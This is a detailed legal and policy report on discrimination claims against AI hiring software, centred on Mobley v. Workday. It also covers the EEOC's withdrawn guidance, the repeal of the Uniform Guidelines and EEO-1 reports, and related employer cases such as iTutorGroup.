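Judge Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match. The software extracts skills from the job posting and from the application or résumé, then determines how closely they match. The employer sees the result as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score".

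The parties disagree about what the Workday Assessment Connector does. Mobley alleges that it uses machine learning to detect when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and recommends those candidates less often, and that it also brings in the pymetrics games. Workday's lawyers told Judge Lin that the connector is only a bridge to other companies' AI products, but they offered no evidence of this. If they are right, any bias in those products came from another vendor.

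Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch with HiredScore. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters. People whom Fetch does not suggest get no rejection email and have little reason to suspect a search took place.

Workday maintains that its AI cannot reject an applicant without the employer's involvement. Judge Lin replied that the claim is about software that takes part in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection. A "low" label can have much the same effect as a rejection if the recruiter opens only the applications marked "strong".

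### The age collective

In February 2025 Mobley asked to bring his age claim together with other applicants. The ADEA uses the group-suit procedure of the federal wage and hours law, which lets "similarly situated" workers sue together in a collective action. Each member has to opt in, whereas a class action covers its members by default. On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective of people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

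She defined that phrase in three parts. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. And either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically. She left the parties to work out which results count as a recommendation, for example whether "good" does or only "strong".

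The requirement for preliminary certification is a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). District courts in the Ninth Circuit decide certification in two stages. In the first, the judge mostly reads the complaint and asks roughly whether its account is plausible. If it is, the only consequence is that potential members receive notice of the case. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to decertify the collective, and the judge then examines the evidence much as she would when deciding whether a claim needs a trial.

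Workday argued that the more evidence the parties had already exchanged, the more Mobley should have to present. Judge Lin thought this unworkable because she would have had to guess how much evidence was still to come, and either side could have gained by withholding documents until after her decision.

Workday opposed the request, arguing that its customers' applicants had too little in common. Some employers never turned on the AI features, and the effects of a feature might vary with each employer's workforce. Judge Lin held that the members did have something in common, a "unified policy" under which Workday's AI recommendation system assessed their applications. Whether that system disadvantages people over forty has the same answer for all of them. The effect might be larger at some employers than at others, and some might show none, but the same is true of the regions of a national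 company, and courts still let employees challenge a company-wide practice together. The definition excludes applicants who failed only an employer's own criteria and applicants to employers that left the AI off.

This reasoning depends on Workday's AI being a single system. Judge Lin accepted that premise based on the allegations, and said Workday could later present evidence that its AI does not work in a unified way.

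Workday also pointed out that Mobley and the four plaintiffs who had joined him were not qualified for every job they sought, sometimes left signs of their age off their applications, and received some interviews or offers. Judge Lin answered that disparate impact plaintiffs need not prove they were qualified, because the injury is having to compete on an unequal footing. That injury is enough to seek an order stopping the practice, though she accepted that an applicant's qualifications could affect whether they can claim damages. The missing signs of age may matter more later. A model can disadvantage older applicants only through something in the data it receives, such as a graduation year or thirty years of listed experience, so the plaintiffs will need to show what data the software received.

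In the same order, Judge Lin quotes Workday's brief as saying that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" during the period at issue. Some accounts instead give this as the number that Workday processed. The figure counts applications, and one person may account for hundreds. It also seems to include applicants of every age and employers that never used an AI feature, since Judge Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition. Software did not necessarily make these decisions, because a recruiter who reads a résumé and clicks a button to decline it has also rejected the applicant using Workday. Workday cited the figure to warn that notice could attract hundreds of millions of plaintiffs. Judge Lin replied that allegations of widespread discrimination are no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

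### How 15,000 people joined

Workday next sought to limit the collective to people scored by Candidate Skills Match, leaving out those scored only by HiredScore. It argued that it had acquired HiredScore after the suit began and that the product used different algorithms on a separate technology platform. On 29 July 2025 Judge Lin ruled that applicants scored by the HiredScore features also belonged in the collective, and HR Dive reported that Workday had to identify the customers that had enabled them. According to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, she regarded the features as part of Workday's job application platform and left the differences between algorithms to the decertification stage. The ruling enlarged the collective, but it also gave Workday more differences to cite at that stage.

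Applicants usually cannot tell whether software scored them, so the court needed a way to let people join before anyone knew. Judge Lin outlined one in a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that August:

1. Applicants fill in an online form, listing every employer to which they have applied through Workday since September 2020.
2. An outside administrator checks those names against Workday's list of employers that enabled an AI feature, and people with a match may opt in.
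3. The parties then ask the employers whether the software recommended each person who joined.

HR Dive reported that Workday did not want applicants to choose from a list of its customers, saying this could harm its customers and its competitive position. Judge Lin therefore proposed that applicants type the customers' names themselves and that Workday pay the extra cost of matching them. The plaintiffs were to pay for social media advertisements. The court approved the final notice plan on 2 December 2025, and more than 15,000 people have since joined.

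Passing the first two steps shows very little about any one applicant. An employer could be on the list because it turned on Spotlight in 2025, long after it rejected the applicant who named it. In the tentative ruling, Judge Lin put the burden on the plaintiffs to show, at final certification, that Workday's AI features had not recommended the members for hire, which made the third step decisive.

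### Whether the ADEA protects applicants from disparate impact

Workday also argued that the ADEA does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which would leave the whole collective without a valid claim. The Supreme Court allowed employees to bring such claims in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). The relevant clause forbids an employer "to limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual of employment opportunities" or otherwise harms that person's "status as an employee". An applicant is an individual but not yet an employee, and the courts disagree about which word controls.

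Two federal appeals courts, each with all its active judges sitting, have sided with employers. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), a 49-year-old applicant for a sales job challenged guidelines that favoured candidates two or three years out of college. The Eleventh Circuit held that the clause protects only people who already work for the employer. The Seventh Circuit reached the same result in *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), where a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job that called for three to seven years' experience. Both courts read "any individual" in light of "status as an employee". Their reading has some historical support, because in 1972 Congress added applicants by name to the matching clause of Title VII but left the ADEA unchanged.

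In *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), a judge in the Northern District of California, where Mobley later sued, had gone the other way and allowed older applicants for accounting jobs to bring the claim. Judge Lin did the same on 6 March 2026, in the ruling that also rejected Workday's *Loper Bright* argument. Bussing reports that Lin was not persuaded by the failure of a proposal in Congress that would have expressly mentioned applicants. Bussing calls Workday's arguments in this motion "sketchy", but that is too harsh for this one, which two full appeals courts have accepted.

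Judge Lin refused Workday an early appeal on this question because it would not advance the case, according to Law360. The Ninth Circuit may therefore not rule on the ADEA claim until much later, perhaps after years of litigation. A ruling for Workday would end the federal age claim and the collective, but not the race, sex and disability claims. In the meantime, because the circuits are split, an applicant in Chicago or Atlanta, whose local federal courts must follow *Kleber* or *Villarreal*, can still pursue the claim by joining Mobley's case in San Francisco.

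### Who holds the evidence

In 2024, Judge Lin let Mobley infer that the software screened people out. To prove it, he needs to link three things for the same applicants: the score or label the software gave them, whether they belong to a protected group, and what the employer then did. Comparable records from a time or place where the software did not score or label applicants would help show that it caused any difference in outcomes between groups. No single party has all these records in a form it is free to hand over.

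| Evidence | Who holds it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers enabled a feature | Workday | Workday gave the plaintiffs a customer list in October 2025 |
| Each applicant's score or label | Workday hosts it, but its customers own it | Plaintiffs must seek it from the employers |
| Race, sex or disability | Employers that asked for it | Plaintiffs must seek it from the employers |
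| Age | Employers, often only as a graduation year or work history | Workday says the data obtained contains none |
| Interviews, offers and rejections | Employers, through Workday's platform | Plaintiffs must seek them from the employers |
| Workday's bias tests | Workday | Privileged |

In May 2025, Judge Lin expected that Workday could supply most of the information the parties needed to notify applicants. Workday hosts the applicant data, can see which customers have enabled AI features, and can find a person's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consents. Its contracts bar it from looking at confidential applicant data but make an exception for court orders. She thought graduation years could serve as a proxy for age, as they had in an earlier case against Google.

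A year later the same contracts kept the data from the plaintiffs. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A party must produce only what is in its possession, custody or control, and under Workday's standard agreement the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content", as CDF Labor Law (2026) reports. The exception for court orders gave Workday no right to obtain the data on demand. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) adds that some employers had answered the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate but did not order it.

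The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to seek evidence from the employers. They received the customer list on 7 October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any third party by January 2026, although they had repeatedly acknowledged that this evidence would be important to keeping the collective together. Two days before their class motion was due, Judge Lin wrote in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". They seemed not to have downloaded some of Workday's documents for months after receiving them. She cancelled the deadline and told them to explain how they would finish the work, suggesting that they might bring in more lawyers.

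### Workday's bias tests and its own workforce

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results. Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects them. According to Maatman and colleagues, she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the testing was for legal advice rather than business, and that no regulator had received the data. She also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by advertising the existence of the tests in an "AI Fact Sheet".

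The ruling gives vendors a reason to route their testing through lawyers, and Maatman and colleagues advise companies to do so. But a party usually cannot rely on a test's good results in court and keep the rest of the test secret, so Workday may have to choose between using its tests as a defence and withholding them. The privilege does not stop the plaintiffs from running their own test if they can get applicants' records from employers.

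The plaintiffs did win access to records about Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers. The records include its EEO-1 reports, which large employers file with the EEOC to report their number of employees by job category, race and sex, and documents from its dealings with the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees federal contractors. Judge Beeler considered the records relevant to whether Workday knew of possible demographic disparities when using the tools.

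EEO-1 reports are unlikely to prove much on their own because they count employees, contain no information about the applicants whom Workday turned away, and do not record age. Workday's knowledge would matter mainly if the plaintiffs tried to revive the disparate treatment claims that Judge Lin dismissed in 2024.

### What a persuasive comparison would look like

The simplest test uses only the software's output. If Candidate Skills Match labels 40% of applicants under forty "strong" but only 25% of those over forty, the impact ratio is 0.63, and the statistics described earlier can show whether the gap might be due to chance. Judge Lin sees the injury as having to compete on an unequal footing, so this evidence might do much to support an order to change the tool. It would not prove that anyone was denied a job because of the tool, since recruiters may have ignored the labels.

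To show that Spotlight affected hiring, an expert would want to know what happened without it. As an invented example, suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each age group every year and turns on Spotlight between one year and the next.

| | Interviews, under 40 | Interviews, 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Year after | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Older applicants already trailed by 20 interviews in the first year, perhaps because of the recruiters or the kind of experience the jobs called for, so Spotlight cannot account for the whole gap of 50 in the second year. The other 30 interviews are the best estimate of the feature's effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. If the employer also rewrote its job postings that spring, the estimate is unreliable. Comparing employers that bought the feature with employers that did not is even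 less reliable, because the buyers may be larger or receive more applications per job.

An expert could repeat this calculation across many employers and combine the results, but each of them would have to supply its records.

### The motions set for March 2027

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify a class action. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports their argument that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also cite a Workday witness's testimony that Workday Recruiting received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. Those totals show the platform's scale, but BIN 1230 gives no measured difference between groups.

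The totals come to about one offer for every thirteen applications, and the odds for a sought-after office job may be much worse. If one application in fifty led to an offer, and employers chose entirely at random, about 13% of people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. Mobley's record was enough to get his claim past a motion to dismiss, but it is weak proof that the software discriminated.

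Workday replied with two filings on 10 November, one opposing the class and the other asking Judge Lin to decertify the age collective. The court has not ruled on Workday's arguments, and this summary of them relies on Bot Mutiny's account. Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers over six years, and describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the three challenged features, Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, were built by two different companies and trained on different data. It also says each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

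The dispute over the class resembles one in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women because local managers made most of the pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion. The Court also said that applicants could sue as a class over a biased test that an employer gave to all of them, and Judge Lin quoted that remark when she certified the collective. The plaintiffs need to persuade her that Workday's software is such a test, while Workday wants her to treat the recruiters who use it like Wal-Mart's local managers. The three separate features help Workday's case, and a class limited to Candidate Skills Match would be easier to defend than one covering all three features.

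Workday's most damaging argument against the age collective is that "there is no evidence" that its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who joined. If that is true, the plaintiffs have not completed the third step of the plan, which was their job under Judge Lin's tentative ruling. They can fairly answer that employers have the proof and that some employers sent them back to Workday, but their own delay in 2025 makes that answer less convincing.

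Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. A disparate impact claim under the ADEA requires a measured difference by age and a link to the challenged practice, and an expert who has neither cannot establish those elements for one plaintiff or for 15,000. Graduation years might provide approximate ages if employers' records include them, but someone would still have to do the analysis.

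Workday's last comparison is limited evidence about whether its software discriminates. Workday says the plaintiffs' sworn declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This undercuts the inference that an unexplained rejection points to the AI. But most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so both outcomes would be expected in both groups whether or not the software discriminates. A real effect would appear as a difference in how often older and younger applicants got through. The declarations can't show that difference because they come only from people who joined the suit.

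Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she decertifies the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, and each would need an employer's records to find out whether the software had scored them.

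## The EEOC's guidance on hiring software and its withdrawal

The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have to collect hiring records from employers by private subpoena. The EEOC can demand the same records when it investigates a complaint. From 2022 to 2024 it published advice for employers on screening tools and then backed Mobley in court. Since January 2025 it has removed the advice, stopped investigating disparate impact and begun repealing the rules that employers have used to check for it, although Congress has not changed the statutes.

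### The 2022 document on disability

In May 2022 the EEOC issued questions and answers on the ADA and the use of software, algorithms and artificial intelligence to assess applicants. The document described three ways a screening tool can lead an employer to break the law.

The employer may fail to provide a reasonable accommodation, a change in procedure that an applicant needs because of a disability. For example, someone who has trouble using a keyboard might need to answer a knowledge test aloud. The tool may also screen out a person whose disability lowers their score but who could do the job, perhaps with an accommodation. One of the EEOC's examples was a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment, including an applicant who stopped working for medical treatment. Finally, the tool may ask about disabilities or in effect conduct a medical examination before the employer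 has made an offer, both of which the ADA forbids.

Another example resembles Mobley's complaint. An applicant with major depression gives negative answers to a personality test's questions about optimism and loses the job as a result. In the EEOC's view, the test may have screened that person out because of the depression.

The EEOC also warned employers about vendors who call their tools "bias-free". The phrase usually means that the vendor has compared results by race and sex. That comparison does little to rule out disability bias, because each person's condition may affect their score differently. Validity studies have the same limit, since a game that measures memory well in most people may not measure it in a blind applicant who cannot see the screen.

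The EEOC said that employers were "in many cases" responsible for hiring tools that another company designed or ran. If an applicant told the vendor that a medical condition made the test difficult and the vendor did nothing, the employer could be liable even if it did not know that the applicant had reported the problem. The EEOC suggested that employers ask vendors whether people with disabilities can use the interface, which alternative formats are available, and whether the tool measures any traits correlated with particular disabilities.

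### The 2023 document on adverse impact

The Title VII document followed in May 2023. The Uniform Guidelines, written for paper tests and interviews, apply to any "selection procedure", meaning any measure an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The EEOC concluded that a software screening tool qualifies if the employer uses it to make or inform such a decision. The word "inform" extends this to tools that only make recommendations, such as one that labels a résumé "low" and leaves the rejection to a recruiter.

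As in 2022, the EEOC said that an employer may be responsible for a discriminatory tool that a vendor built, and for the acts of a vendor it has authorized to act on its behalf. It said employers should at least ask the vendor whether it has checked for substantially lower selection rates in any protected group. If the vendor's answer is wrong, the employer could still be liable. An employer that relied on the vendor's assurance might have a contract claim against the vendor, but the assurance would not defeat the applicant's claim.

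The EEOC illustrated the four-fifths rule with a personality test scored by an algorithm. In the example, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass, so the selection rates are 60% and 30%. The impact ratio is 0.5, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The gap is about 3.1 standard errors, so it is also statistically significant.

The EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that it might not accept compliance with the rule as proof that a tool was lawful.

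The EEOC was also unusually specific about the last step of a disparate impact case, in which the plaintiff points to a less harmful alternative. Developers often compare several models before choosing one, and the EEOC said that an employer developing a tool may be liable if it passes over an equally effective algorithm with less adverse impact. A vendor's development records could therefore become evidence against its customer.

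### How much the advice counted in court

Such guidance tells the public how an agency interprets the law, and the EEOC noted in its documents that they lacked the force of law. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which *Loper Bright* left in place, a judge may give an agency's interpretation as much weight as its reasoning deserves, considering among other things whether the agency has been consistent. As Chang notes, in the dispute over Mobley's age claim, Judge Lin took the position that *Skidmore* respect extends to EEOC guidance.

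The withdrawal therefore reduces the documents' authority without making their reasoning wrong. A plaintiff can still argue that a résumé scorer is a selection procedure, because that follows from the definition of the term, but can no longer cite the documents as the EEOC's current position.

Both documents dealt with the employer's liability. They described vendors as possible agents to explain why an employer might be liable for a vendor's acts, but left open whether an applicant could sue the vendor directly. In *Mobley*, the EEOC argued that an applicant could.

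### The brief in *Mobley*

In a friend-of-the-court brief filed on 9 April 2024, the EEOC assumed Mobley's allegations were true and urged Judge Lin to let his suit go ahead on any of his three theories.

- **Employment agency.** The EEOC argued that the term covers businesses that screen applicants and refer them to employers. On Mobley's account Workday did both, for a great many employers.
- **Indirect employer.** Here the EEOC relied on Workday's alleged power over access to jobs at other companies. The Ninth Circuit had accepted a similar theory in *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000), about a skills test that the state required of public school teachers. Local school districts employed the teachers, but the state could keep an applicant out of all those jobs.
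- **Agent.** The EEOC argued that employers had delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday, which made it their agent and so an "employer" under the statutes.

Judge Lin ruled for Mobley only on the agent theory, which several appeals courts had already supported, so the EEOC's later change in position hurts his case less than it might have.

### From the removed pages to the closed files

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and made Andrea Lucas, a sitting commissioner, acting chair of the EEOC. The agency removed its AI guidance from its website on 27 January, according to Chang. The same week, Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, which left the EEOC without its three-member quorum until October. Without a quorum it could not vote to repeal regulations, but a chair can take down technical advice without a vote.

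Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed on 23 April 2025, covers far more than hiring software. Section 2 commits the government to eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Section 4 tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing provisions that impose this liability, and names Title VII among them. The order also told the Attorney General and the EEOC's chair to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on disparate impact.

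In September 2025 the Associated Press reported on an internal EEOC memo that carried this out. Field offices had until 30 September to close every pending charge based only on disparate impact, and until the end of October to send the people who had filed them notices of their right to sue. A charge is the complaint that a worker or applicant must normally file with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, and they have 90 days to sue after receiving the notice. An applicant whose charge is closed can therefore still sue, but has to investigate the company's software at their own expense.

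The EEOC has since written this priority into a National Enforcement Plan. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the agency justified stopping these investigations partly on the ground that disparate treatment is more egregious. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat left on the commission, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Her objection points to a weakness in the plan, because there is seldom evidence that anyone intended a model's biased results. The EEOC can still pursue employers that deliberately set software to reject a protected group, as in its earlier settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup.

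### The Justice Department's narrower disparate impact

In February 2026 Lucas asked the Justice Department whether disparate impact liability is constitutional as the EEOC applies it. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June. It concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

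The office starts from the rule that government may not discriminate by race or push private parties to do so. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so if a difference in results is enough to create liability, employers will monitor their results and adjust their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' exam case. To avoid the conflict with the Constitution, the office reads Title VII's disparate impact provisions as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, so that a practice would be unlawful only if its effects strongly suggest intent.

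That reading changes all three steps of a case.

| Step | Usual reading | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | The plaintiff must also, from the complaint onward, show that outside factors and other practices did not cause it |
| Business necessity | The defendant proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Practices are presumed job-related, and the employer need only show that they are "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose |
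| Alternatives | The plaintiff shows a less harmful practice that serves the employer's needs | The plaintiff needs particular evidence that an available alternative is equally effective |

For a screening tool, the change to business necessity would matter most. An employer would hardly need a validity study to show that matching résumés to a job posting is rational. The presumption would also cover the kind of test at issue in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court decision that created disparate impact liability. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Duke Power introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, which a defender of the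 office's reading could call suspicious, but the Court did not base its decision on that suspicion.

The statute's history is also a problem for the office. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court placed the burden of persuasion on business justification on the plaintiff. As the office recounts, Congress overrode that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which amended Title VII to require the employer to demonstrate job-relatedness and business necessity. Presuming that a practice is job-related restores much of the advantage that Congress took from employers. The history better supports the office on causation, because Congress kept the *Wards Cove* requirement that plaintiffs isolate the specific practice behind a disparity.

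The office also wrote in the opinion that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that retrains a model until Black and white applicants pass at similar rates could fit that description, although the EEOC had encouraged employers in 2023 to reduce adverse impact when they found it. *Ricci* offers the vendor some protection. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. That might cover training a model.

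The opinion guides federal agencies but does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell advised its clients. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that defendants will still use its arguments. Workday and other vendors may use them too. If the Supreme Court adopted them, most claims about screening tools would become much harder to win.

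### Repeal of the Uniform Guidelines

The Office of Legal Counsel also found the Guidelines' rules on validity studies unlawful. The Office called the process "incomprehensible" and said it went far beyond what Title VII requires, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Some specialists in personnel testing had wanted the Guidelines gone for other reasons. In *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection*, McDaniel, Kepes and Banks (2011) argued that the Guidelines rest on an outdated belief that an employer must prove a test's validity separately in each workplace.

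The EEOC's plans, published in July 2026, split the repeal into two rules. One would remove the Guidelines' interpretation of the law, including the four-fifths rule and the standards for validity studies. The other would remove the duty to keep records that show a selection procedure's effect by race, sex and ethnicity. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC listed the first as ready for a final decision, while the second still had to go out for public comment. In October, the EEOC sent the proposed repeal to the White House for review, a sign that the repeal was close, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

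On 8 December 2026 the EEOC rescinded what WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026) calls "nearly 50-year-old guidelines" for evaluating hiring and promotion. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. The July plan expected an effective date of January 2027.

The repeal of the Guidelines may hurt employers more than they expect. National Law Review points out that the business necessity defence is in the statute, but the Guidelines supplied an accepted method of proving it. An employer that followed the method had something close to a safe harbour. Now an employer sued by a private plaintiff must persuade a judge that its validity study is good enough, and the judge may well still apply the old standards. The EEOC said that its repeal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, which it had adopted jointly with the Labor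 and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission.

### The end of workforce reports

On the same day, the commissioners voted 2–1 to end the yearly EEO-1 reports on the make-up of companies' workforces. The EEOC had required these reports since 1966 from private companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50. It had proposed the repeal in July, also by a 2–1 vote.

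Lucas argues that the reports encourage the discrimination they were meant to expose. WGAU reports her saying that employers have an incentive to manage the numbers when they "know the reported disparities in their workforce composition may attract enforcement scrutiny." In *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), she told NPR that after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 some companies published their figures and then made hiring or promotion decisions by race or sex, in some cases paying managers to meet diversity targets. Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026) also reports a constitutional objection, that the government was making employers sort their staff by race even when nobody had accused them of anything. Another objection is the burden, which the EEOC had put at 5.2 million hours and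 about $273 million a year. According to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026), the agency said in its proposal that the data "is unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws".

Kotagal answered in July that there was no evidence the reports themselves cause employers to discriminate. At the December meeting she described an EEOC suit, settled in April, that accused the waste company Allied Services of rejecting qualified women for jobs as garbage truck drivers. The reports showed that in four years the company had employed one woman in a workforce of about 50. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the data let investigators see quickly which employers deserved attention.

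Lucas correctly replies that the EEOC can still subpoena data during an investigation, but an investigation usually starts with a complaint, and an applicant ranked 900th by a screening tool rarely knows enough to file one. The commissioners can open a case themselves if they have some reason to suspect an employer, and the reports gave them one. The reports were imprecise evidence, though, because a company whose screening tool rejected most Black applicants could still report a diverse workforce if it recruited many of its employees another way.

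### What private plaintiffs can and cannot replace

Applicants can still sue under Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA, whatever the EEOC's priorities. Title VII's disparate impact provision and the ADA's ban on criteria that screen out people with disabilities are in statutes, which no agency can repeal. In December 2025, as Chang notes, the Justice Department did remove disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, but that form of liability existed only in the regulations.

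But private suits do not fully replace federal ones. The EEOC can seek relief for a group of applicants without having a class certified, under *General Telephone Co. of the Northwest v. EEOC* (1980), so it would avoid the dispute over common questions now under way in *Mobley*. It can also subpoena an employer's applicant records before any lawsuit is filed. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so a private plaintiff who wins a disparate impact case can expect at most an order to change the practice, back pay and similar relief. For a lawyer considering one rejected applicant's case, that recovery is small compared with the cost of an expert who can analyse a model.

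States enforce their own discrimination laws, and some have added rules for hiring software. Several also collect workforce data. Barnes & Thornburg's *The End of an Era* (2026) lists California, Illinois and Minnesota among the states with reporting requirements that the federal repeal does not affect.

The loss of applicant data could do more lasting damage to claims about screening tools. According to Seyfarth, the Guidelines' record-keeping rules and the EEO-1 together gave employers their legal basis for asking applicants about race, ethnicity and sex. Large companies will probably continue to ask, since Title VII itself requires them to keep records relevant to a discrimination claim, and National Law Review warns that destroying such records could hurt an employer in court. An employer that stops asking would have no answers to destroy, and its vendor would have none from which to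 calculate an impact ratio. A rejected applicant who sued would have to estimate other applicants' race and sex from their names, or find them and ask.

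## Cases against employers that used screening tools

An applicant who sues the employer does not have to show that the defendant was an employer's agent. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all forbid employers to discriminate in hiring, and the company with the vacancy is plainly the employer. It can be liable even if it bought the tool, because Title VII's disparate impact provision applies to a defendant that "uses" a practice, whoever designed it. In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost over two commercial aptitude tests that it had not written. The ADA is more explicit, defining discrimination to include taking part in a contract that has the effect of subjecting applicants to discrimination.

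Not knowing how a screening tool works can hurt an employer in court, because the employer may have to prove that the tool is job-related. If the vendor keeps the model secret and never studied its validity for the job, the employer has little evidence to offer.

### iTutorGroup and the coded age limit

The three companies that traded as iTutorGroup taught English online to students in China and hired thousands of tutors in the United States each year, according to the EEOC (2022). The agency sued them for age discrimination in May 2022, alleging that they had programmed their recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 people.

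According to Legal Dive, the rule came to light after a woman applied with her real date of birth and iTutorGroup immediately rejected her. About a day later she submitted the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. Since nothing else had changed, her age was almost certainly the reason for the rejection.

The case was unusually simple because the EEOC alleged that somebody had chosen the age limits and put them into the program. The agency did not need selection rates or an account of what a model had learned from its data. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the outcome an AI settlement in the title of *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement*, but nothing in the EEOC's account involves machine learning. The case therefore establishes little about tools that rank people by patterns in their résumés.

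Few applicants could repeat the woman's experiment on such a tool, because removing the clues to their age from a résumé would also remove some of their qualifications. The system might also identify the second application as a duplicate.

iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, which the EEOC (2023) announced that September. Split equally among 200 people, that would be $1,825 each, and there were more than 200. The company also accepted terms meant to prevent further discrimination, with the EEOC monitoring compliance. Those terms may have had little practical effect, since Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2024) notes that iTutorGroup had ceased hiring.

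The parties settled, so no judge ruled on whether iTutorGroup's tutors, who worked from home, were employees. The ADEA does not protect independent contractors. Jeffrey Burstein, an EEOC regional attorney quoted by HRD, argued that companies that "closely control the way fully remote workers perform their jobs" employ those workers.

### Harper v. Sirius XM

Arshon Harper, who is Black, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM but not iCIMS, the vendor whose software it uses to handle applications. He applied for about 150 jobs at Sirius XM and says it rejected him for all but one, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025). He alleges that the software scores and ranks applicants on their schools, home zip codes and employment histories, all of which can stand in for race, and that it learned from past hiring decisions and so repeats their bias.

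The proposed class action alleges both disparate impact and intentional discrimination. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) reports that Harper is suing under Title VII and Section 1981, which guarantees people of all races the same right to make contracts. He wants Sirius XM to stop using the tool or change it substantially, and to pay compensatory and punitive damages.

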